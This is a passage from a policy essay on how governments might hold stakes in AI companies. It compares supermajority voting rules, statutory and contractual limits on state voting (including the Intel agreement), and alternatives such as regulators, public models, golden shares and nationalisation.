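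A supermajority rule addresses the critics' concern by making the state's shares harder to use for a takeover. But it also makes the shares harder to use against a founder who is abusing their power, which is why supporters want a public stake. To block action, a founder would need to keep only three of the seven commissioners satisfied.

Congress could reduce the risk of deadlock over choosing directors by letting each party's commissioners choose some of them. If the public could fill five seats on a ten-member board, the four commissioners from the president's party might choose three directors and the other three commissioners two. The president's party would then need three more directors to reach a majority of six, whereas a party that chose all five would need only one more.

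### Votes to act and votes to stop

A rule requiring five votes on a seven-member commission can favour either caution or the company, depending on what happens when fewer than five commissioners agree. If a company needs five approvals to release a model, three commissioners can block the release. If it may go ahead unless five object, three can allow the release by not objecting.

At ZDF, Brender's opponents had only seven of the 14 votes, too few to dismiss anyone by majority. But his contract was about to end, and renewing it required nine votes, so they could block the renewal.

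To apply such rules to decisions about AI models, the commission would need Congress or the company's charter to give it a veto like that of a golden share. The best rule for each decision would depend on whether wrongly approving it or wrongly rejecting it was easier to reverse. One possible set of rules for a seven-member commission is below.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the commissioners disagree |
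| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay a public release for 60 days | Three | The opposition can get a delay on its own |
| Delay it for longer | Five | The company may release the model |
| Publish the model's weights | Five | The weights stay private |
| Allow a new military use | Five | The use does not begin |
| Relax the model's rules on surveillance or illegal orders | Six | The old rules stay |
| Suspend a dangerous use for 30 days | Three | The opposition can suspend it on its own |

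A short delay to a model's release does relatively little harm and gives outside experts time to test the model. A long delay should need support from both parties, because it could ruin a company or let a president keep a powerful model from the public while officials used it. Publishing the weights, unlike a delay, can't be undone once other people have copies.

Military use and changes to a model's instructions pose the greatest danger of helping sitting leaders keep power, so it makes sense to require many votes to begin either one and few to suspend it. The six-vote rule would still fail if the president had two friendly independents on the commission, but two would be harder to find than one, and the other party would be more likely to notice.

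Low voting thresholds for blocking action carry their own risk. Three commissioners could threaten one delay after another until a company hired their friends or changed how its chatbot discussed their party. Limiting these delays to one per model would help, as would requiring the commissioners to publish their reasons.

Intelsat's 60-day rule might suit budgets and contracts, where a decision eventually has to be made. Applying it to the rules on surveillance would be dangerous, because a president's party could wait for the threshold to fall.

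## What happens when the law limits how a government may vote its shares?

A five-vote rule makes it harder for one party to decide how the state votes its shares in an AI firm. A law or contract can go further and limit what the state may do with those votes, whoever controls them. It might forbid the state to vote, cap the number of votes it can use, tie its votes to other shareholders', or let it vote only on listed matters.

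### The limits in American law

The simplest limit is a ban on voting, as in the CARES Act, the coronavirus relief law of 2020. The act let the Treasury take shares in companies that borrowed from it, but under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code the Treasury secretary "shall not exercise voting power" over common stock acquired this way.

The 2008 bank rescue law, codified in *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, barred the Treasury from buying a listed bank's troubled assets unless it also received a warrant for some of the bank's stock. The Treasury could accept a warrant for preferred stock, nonvoting ordinary shares, or voting shares that it agreed not to vote.

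Federal employees own shares in thousands of companies through their retirement fund, the Thrift Savings Plan. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code bars the plan's board, every other government agency and the employees from voting those shares. It also requires the stock funds to track market indexes, so officials can't reward a company by buying its shares. But the voting ban doesn't cover the private firms that manage the investments, and those firms have cast the votes. If the government owned half of OpenAI on these terms, a private fund manager could cast the votes for that half, so choosing the manager would matter as much as choosing a commissioner.

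Officials have also chosen to limit their own voting. In 2010 the Treasury backed all 15 candidates for the board of Citigroup, one of the rescued banks, but voted "proportionally" on executive pay, according to elEconomista's *Treasury votes for Citigroup reverse share split*. In this practice, called mirrored voting, the state splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so if 60% of their votes are in favour, 60% of the state's are too. At General Motors, the Obama administration promised to vote only on core matters, such as the choice of directors and major transactions.

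In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes capping or suspending the state's votes in AI companies. The government would either take no board seats or fill its seats with independent people who have a narrow financial mandate. Kalash wants ordinary laws, not shareholder pressure, to settle questions of safety and content, because a state that could instruct the models might use them for surveillance or ideological control.

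### What silent shares do to a vote

Banning a government from voting its shares can change who controls a company. In an AI company with 100 votes, the founders might hold 30 and outside investors 70. If the state buys 40 from the outside investors, they keep 30. The table shows how many more votes the founders need to win under each rule, if all the other shareholders vote. An ordinary proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, and a merger needs a majority of all the votes that exist.

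| Rule for the state's 40 shares | More votes needed for an ordinary proposal | More votes needed for a merger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state votes freely | 21 | 21 |
| The shares keep their votes, but the state stays away | 1 | 21 |
| The shares lose their votes | 1 | 1 |
| The state keeps 10 votes and the other 30 lapse | 6 | 6 |
| Mirrored voting | 1 | 1 |
| The state votes with a board that backs the founders | None | None |

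If the state does not vote, the founders cast 30 of the 60 votes and need just one more to win. Before the state bought its shares, they needed 21 more, so the state's expensive purchase has made them much more powerful. If the state must vote with the board, and the board agrees with the founders, its 40 votes join their 30 and the remaining investors cannot win.

The two options in the 2008 law affect mergers differently. Suppose the state holds 50 of the 100 votes and may not use them. A merger needs 51 votes, so it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. The ban therefore blocks every merger, and officials can't make an exception because voting yes would break the law. If the state's shares had no votes at all, 26 of the other 50 votes would be enough.

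Attending a meeting but abstaining can have the opposite effect from staying away. At a company that counts abstentions as votes against a proposal, as Tesla does, 40 abstentions would have the same effect as 40 votes against the founders, so anyone drafting a voting ban has to check the company's rules.

New non-voting shares avoid most of these problems. If the company had issued them to the state instead, the public would own part of the company, but the founders would still hold 30 of the 100 votes and the outsiders 70.

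### Intel's promise to vote with the board

The US government's Intel shares are ordinary voting shares, though some accounts describe them as non-voting. Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025) requires the Commerce Department to vote with the board on every candidate and proposal, including those from other shareholders. The department must also attend every shareholder meeting so that its shares count towards the quorum. It may not help other shareholders act without a meeting unless the board recommends it.

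The vote results from Intel's annual meeting in May 2026 show how much this mattered. The government could have voted at most 433.3 million shares, about 8.6% of the company by then. Intel releases some of these shares only as the government makes further payments. The last column assumes that the government voted all of them with the board, and shows what the results would have been if it had voted them all against the board.

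| Proposal | Support as counted | Support if the government had switched sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elect Steve Sanghi, the least popular candidate | 91.3% | 77.8% |
| Amend the employee share plan | 84.3% | 70.8% |
| Separate the jobs of chair and chief executive | 11.8% | 25.3% |
| Report on human rights checks | 10.0% | 23.5% |
| Report on the risks of exposure to China | 2.9% | 16.5% |

None of these results, or any others at the meeting, would have changed. The last row is still odd, because if Intel's board opposed the China report, as boards usually do with shareholders' proposals, President Trump's Commerce Department had to vote against it. Nine months earlier, in August 2025, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign after a senator raised concerns about Tan's investments in Chinese companies.

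The promise would matter more in a close fight over the board. The government's shares made up as much as 13% of the votes on most questions at the meeting, so investors trying to replace the directors would need about 58% of the other votes instead of just over half. Intel warned in 2025 that the arrangement would reduce other shareholders' influence over the choice of directors.

One shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued over this and other parts of the deal. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that the directors could have issued non-voting stock but "grabbed the voting power" for themselves. No court has ruled on whether they acted improperly, but the arithmetic supports his narrower point that the promise helps them keep their seats.

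### Restraint or capture

A government cannot use its shares to check an AI firm unless it can vote them, but voting rights also give sitting leaders a power worth capturing. The law could allow votes only on listed matters, but a bad list could leave the government unable to check the firm while still giving leaders votes worth capturing.

The Commerce Department must normally vote its Intel shares with the board, but it may vote as it likes on anything that would break its agreement with Intel, make the agreement much harder for Intel to keep, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the federal government. The same terms would be a problem at an AI company, because they could let the government vote freely on surveillance but not on safety. If shareholders proposed outside safety tests and the board objected, the department would have to vote against the tests. If the board asked shareholders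 to approve a ban on helping the government watch political opponents, the department would normally have to support the ban, but it could vote against it by claiming that the ban would damage the company's relationship with the government.

A better list would let the state vote against a merger with a rival, a sale of the company or extra votes for the founders, but not on directors. This would stop founders from strengthening their position and deny a president the best means of taking over the firm, which is voting in a friendly board. But the state would also lose its best means of restraining the firm, and it would have little influence over the models, because directors and executives decide what to train and release.

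Congress could let the government vote against candidates for the board but never nominate or support one. A government with half the votes might reject one candidate after another until the company offered a friend of the president. A limit of one rejection per seat each year would weaken that threat, but it would also let a founder replace a rejected candidate with someone just as obedient to him or her.

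### Who could enforce the limit

Only Intel and the Commerce Department have rights under the voting clause in their agreement, so an ordinary shareholder can't use it to make the department keep its promise. Intel's directors would have good reason to sue if the department voted against them, but they could also agree to change the promise. An amendment needs only a signature from each side, not a shareholder vote, so a board that wanted to please the president could give the government back its freedom to vote.

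Intel might not get much from suing the government over its votes. It has told investors that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain" because of the legal defences available. The agreement sends disputes to two federal courts. One of them, the Court of Federal Claims, mostly awards money, and it would be hard to put a price on losing a director. The agreement expressly lets the department ask for a court order if Intel fails to help it sell its shares, but gives Intel no matching right to an order about votes.

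A ban in a statute would be easier to enforce in a close board election. Delaware's Court of Chancery can decide who won a contested board seat, and a shareholder could ask it to ignore votes the government had no right to cast. The court would only have to tell the company which votes to count, without ordering the president or a department to do anything.

The most reliable limit would be in the company's charter. If the charter gives the state's shares no votes, there are no state votes to count, and nobody has to sue to block them.

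Paisner wants a court to cancel the government's shares, and its votes with them, rather than enforce the limit on those votes. He argues that no law allowed the government to take the shares. He filed the case in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved it to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

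### Lifting the limit in an emergency

Declaring an emergency gives an American president only the powers that Congress has already provided for emergencies, so a declaration alone should not cancel a statutory ban on the government voting its shares. Congress can still repeal the ban, and might do so if the president's party controlled both houses. But Congress has also used emergency laws to impose voting limits, as it did in 2008 and 2020.

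A voting ban can fail without being repealed if it covers only shares acquired in a particular way. The 2008 limit applied to stock that the Treasury received through warrants. In June 2009, the Treasury agreed to exchange its preferred stock in Citigroup for common shares. It received about 7.7 billion of them, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Plan to Sell Citigroup Common Stock*, and voted them at the 2010 meeting. The CARES Act ban also covers only stock acquired under one section of that law. Neither ban applies to the Intel shares, which the government obtained in return for chip subsidies. A limit for AI companies should therefore cover all voting shares the government holds, however it acquired them.

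The voting limit in Intel's contract would be easier to lift, because the Commerce Department can amend the contract alone if a new federal statute makes that necessary. A short clause in a defence bill telling the department to vote its shares in the interest of national security would probably be enough.

The president might be able to release the department from its promise without Congress. The agreement does not require the department to vote in a way that conflicts with "applicable Laws", and it defines laws to include government orders and requests, "whether or not having the force of law". Read literally, this could let a written request from the White House excuse the department. A court might well reject a reading that made the promise almost worthless, but the department could have used its votes to replace a board before any judge ruled. Defining law as statutes and court orders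 would remove the problem.

### Pressure without votes

The government had no Intel votes when it put the most pressure on the company. Trump publicly demanded Tan's resignation on August 7, 2025. Tan went to the White House on August 11, and Intel agreed to issue the shares on August 22. Paisner's complaint quotes Trump as saying afterwards that Tan had arrived "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Tan kept his job, and the complaint calls the episode extortion. Intel was also waiting for billions of dollars in grants, so it had reason to accept even without the threat to Tan.

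A year later, Intel consulted the government on a decision that did not require its vote. Before announcing a $15 billion sale of new shares in August 2026, Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved of the plan, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Lutnick learned of the sale before investors did and had a chance to object, although Intel had said the government would get no information rights.

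The call may have been an ordinary courtesy, since companies often speak to their largest investor before selling shares. Nobody knows whether Tan would have gone ahead if Lutnick had objected. But Lutnick's department also controls subsidies and chip exports, so his disapproval could have hurt Intel more than another investor's would.

A government can also influence a company through a contract. Under the *Exchange Agreement* (2009) between the Treasury and Citigroup, the bank needed the Treasury's approval to pay its senior executives more than 60% of an earlier year's bonuses. It also needed the Treasury's written consent for any important change to its policy on lobbying the government. Neither requirement depended on a shareholder vote. A similar clause at an AI company could require the government's consent to any change in the rules for using the company's models, so a limit on voting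 would achieve little unless it also covered such contracts.

Voting limits still matter even when a government can pressure a company in other ways. Pressure works when the company's leaders want something from the government or fear losing it, and they can refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model. Trump got Intel shares from Tan but not the resignation he had asked for. With a majority of Intel's votes, he could have replaced the board and had Tan dismissed without Tan's cooperation. A voting limit removes that option, and it matters most when the state's stake is large and the chief executive is willing to refuse.

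A limit on voting would do more if private requests were harder to hide. Lutnick's approval of the share sale became public only because people who knew about it spoke to Semafor. Congress could require companies in which the government owns shares to disclose any conversation in which an official approved, opposed or asked for a business decision, with a short delay for military secrets. Under that rule, Tan might still have made the call, but investors would have known about it when they decided whether to buy the new shares.

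## Would other tools spread power better than a shareholding?

A government that cannot vote its shares freely has little power as a shareholder to restrain an AI firm's leaders, so it may look for other ways to restrain them. Apart from the money they would raise, these alternatives differ mainly in who gets to decide, who can take that power away, and what a hostile government (one whose leaders would misuse AI to stay in office) would inherit.

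A tax paid in cash changes the least. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed one on data centres' energy use, and others would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Nathan Sanders and Schneier favour such taxes to share the wealth, but look to other measures for control. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of training a model. A 50% tax on it would raise the total cost by 5%, which might make a company train slightly less but would not make it train more safely. The company's leaders would still make every decision. Congress could repeal the tax, and a hostile government would inherit little except the revenue and the chance to exempt companies it favoured.

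### A regulator that can stop a training run

Dario Amodei published an outline on November 30, 2026 for a law that would restrain AI companies, including Anthropic, without any public shareholding. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The law would have five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

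- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model (one of the most capable) or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine each model. The government could block its release, its internal use or its training.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
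- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
- The law would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period.

The evaluators would give the government much of the early warning that a public director could. The regulator could then stop a dangerous project, but it could not choose the company's leaders or tell them what to build. A hostile government would therefore inherit less power over the company than if the state held a majority of the shareholder votes.

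A government that approves new models could still demand favours in return for its permission. Officials might hold up a model until the company dropped a ban on using it for surveillance, or block its public release while intelligence agencies used it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, also warns against overly broad regulatory power. A company could challenge a refusal in court, but a new model loses much of its value within months, so the company might give in before a judge ruled.

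Amodei would also leave some power outside the federal government. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval his view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. If a president stopped enforcing the federal law, California could still enforce its own, and injured customers could still sue. But no state could permit a model that the federal government had blocked.

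Whether regulation spreads power depends heavily on what happens when the regulator does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a weaker framework, in which a federal testing centre must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the centre misses a deadline. This deadline rule would benefit company leaders whenever Congress gave the centre too few staff. If a missed deadline blocked the model instead, a president could stop every company by leaving the centre unstaffed, then appoint staff to approve models from companies that obeyed. Sending late cases to a court would avoid both problems, though judges would need expert help.

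Regulation could also concentrate power among the companies themselves. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. If the rules cost each developer $20 million a year, they would take up 0.1% of a $20 billion annual budget but 20% of a $100 million one. However, Amodei's plan targets frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. An industry-wide limit on the pace of development may be a better reason for suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and a limit might help it stay ahead.

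### A public model that anyone can copy

Nathan Sanders and Schneier propose an "AI Public Option", in which federal or state governments build and run their own models. Private companies would have to match or beat these models to win business. The companies' leaders would keep their formal authority, but customers who disliked their decisions could switch to a public model.

Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists ten institutions behind the model's first version, none of them a government ministry. Anyone can download the model's weights, and the developers also publish its training data and code.

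Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks make it hard for the model to compete. A new version in July added images and audio, and the Swiss technology company Proton now offers it in an AI assistant. Nathan Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance.

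Apertus poses little threat yet to the leaders of the largest AI companies, which have far greater resources. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million hours of processor time to Apertus and related research, enough to run about 1,140 chips continuously for a year. By comparison, Anthropic's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion.

Apertus does more to protect people from a hostile government. The Swiss cabinet appoints the board of the federal universities, which helps pay for the model, so the cabinet could try to end the funding or influence the next version. But it could not recall the copies people have already downloaded. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties could keep running those copies on their own computers, and researchers could search a new version's data and code for political bias.

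That protection would be hard to keep if a public model became as capable as the best private ones. The public lab could not safely publish its weights, and keeping them secret could give the politicians who control the lab exclusive access to the model. A public competitor therefore spreads power best when its model is good enough for ordinary work but well short of decisive AI.

### Shares in everyone's hands

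Sam Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", which, as Quartz describes it, would give every citizen an allocation of tokens to spend, sell or donate. Citizens would get the use of AI but not a say in it, because the company would still decide which requests its model refused.

Voting shares would give citizens some control, but only if citizens used their votes. Suppose citizens directly own 50 of an AI company's 100 votes, the founders 30 and other investors 20. If citizens cast a tenth of their votes, they and the other investors together have 25, and the founders win any ordinary vote alone. Citizens and the other investors could outvote the founders only if citizens cast more than 20% of their votes. Letting citizens delegate their votes to a union or a safety group would help.

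A hostile government would inherit no votes under this arrangement. To get them, it would have to take property from millions of people, which would be hard to do quietly. But citizens might give up their power voluntarily. Russia gave its people privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply or put them into funds that failed, while managers and a few rich investors gained control of the companies. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this, but people who needed the money might resent it.

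### A veto over a few decisions

Avi-Yonah thinks the main advantage of Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax is its potential to regulate AI companies, but that the limited voting rights they propose are not enough. He wants the government to have a golden share that gives it "regulatory control", like the one at U.S. Steel and those Britain used to oversee its privatised utilities. He does not list the decisions the share would cover. If the control were open-ended, a hostile government could inherit nearly as much power as it would from a majority of the votes.

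A safer golden share would apply only to decisions named in the company's charter, such as selling the company, moving its model weights abroad or dropping its rules against illegal surveillance. Founders would need ministers' approval to take these steps, but ministers could not order the company to do anything. The charter could prevent the company from cancelling the share without the government's consent.

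The list of decisions that need ministers' consent should favour those that come up rarely, because each request gives ministers a chance to ask for something in return. A company might put itself up for sale once in a decade. If it needed consent for every new model and released one every two months, ministers would have 30 chances in five years.

A veto also does not restrain the government that holds it. If a president wanted a company to drop its rules against surveillance, the government would approve the change. The golden share would protect those rules from sitting leaders only if somebody else, such as the opposition's members on a commission, also had to approve the change.

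### Turning the companies into agencies

The most radical option is full public ownership. Schneier and Sanders propose it in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, but only if the two companies fail financially. Anthropic's stock market listing in November suggests that it, at least, is far from failing.

They would split each company in two. Public laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, while local or regional utilities would own and run the computers. Employees would earn civil-service pay.

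Under nationalization, the founders would lose all their power over the companies. The president would probably gain the right to appoint the companies' heads and, after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, to dismiss them at will. If the government had owned Anthropic, the Pentagon would not have needed the company's consent to remove Claude's restrictions. Congress could refuse to fund the companies, but a hostile government would already have their models.

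Giving the data centres to local utilities is the part of the plan most likely to spread power. If cities and states owned them, a president who wanted to misuse a model would need help from many separately elected governments. The federal government could build its own data centres instead, but that would take time and be hard to hide.

Schneier and Sanders point to the public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. People in those countries who distrust the public model can use a private one. Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic would remove two of the strongest private alternatives.

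### What supporters of a public stake can reply

Supporters of state ownership can argue that regulation is easier to undo than ownership. A president can appoint a regulator who never enforces the rules, without asking Congress to repeal them, while shares remain public property until the government sells them. But a state shareholder can also fail to vote its shares, and the US government sold its stakes in AIG and General Motors within about five years.

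Durability also helps a hostile government that inherits the power. Suppose a power does good worth *B* in a year when well-meaning leaders hold it and harm worth *H* in a year when hostile ones do. If the chance of a hostile government is *h*, the power is worth creating only when

*h* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Making the power last twice as long doubles both the expected good and the expected harm, so it doesn't change which is larger. If a hostile government would do 19 times as much harm as a benign one would do good, a 5% chance of a hostile government cancels the expected benefit. Decisive AI could make the harm far greater than that.

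Supporters of state ownership have a stronger argument when they say that most of the alternatives cannot remove a dangerous chief executive. A regulator might stop one training run, but the same person would plan the next. A state with a majority of shareholder votes could replace that person.

A law could give the government some of a shareholder's power over who runs an AI firm. American bank regulators can remove a bank's directors and executives for serious misconduct after a hearing, and the courts can review the decision. An AI regulator with the same power could remove an abusive founder. A hostile government would need evidence of misconduct to use it, and could not choose the replacement. The law would be less useful against a founder whose plans were worrying but could not yet be proved.

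### Adding a passive stake

A government can combine most of these tools with a passive stake, such as 5% of a company in new non-voting shares. A golden share could then give the government the vetoes. The government could also give the non-voting shares directly to citizens, who would receive any dividends. Because these shares carry no votes, the founders would not gain power from citizens failing to vote.

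A passive stake is harder to combine with regulation, because even a small one gives the government some reason to go easy on the company. Quartz reports that Warren fears a stake would also tempt Washington to rescue a failing AI company. A public competitor creates a similar conflict. If a good public model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion, so it might prefer its own model to stay mediocre. Turning the companies into agencies rules out a passive stake, since the state would own everything.

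The table compares the alternatives with a majority public stake.

| Tool | Company leaders' power | Sitting leaders' power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash tax | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Regulator that can block training | Falls, because they need permission | Rises, but they cannot choose executives |
| Public competitor | Falls if its model is good enough | Hardly changes if the model is open; rises if it is secret |
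| Citizens' own voting shares | Falls only if enough citizens vote | Hardly changes |
| Golden share for a few named decisions | Falls on those decisions | Rises slightly |
| Public agencies | Disappears | Rises most |
| Majority public stake | Falls sharply | Rises sharply |
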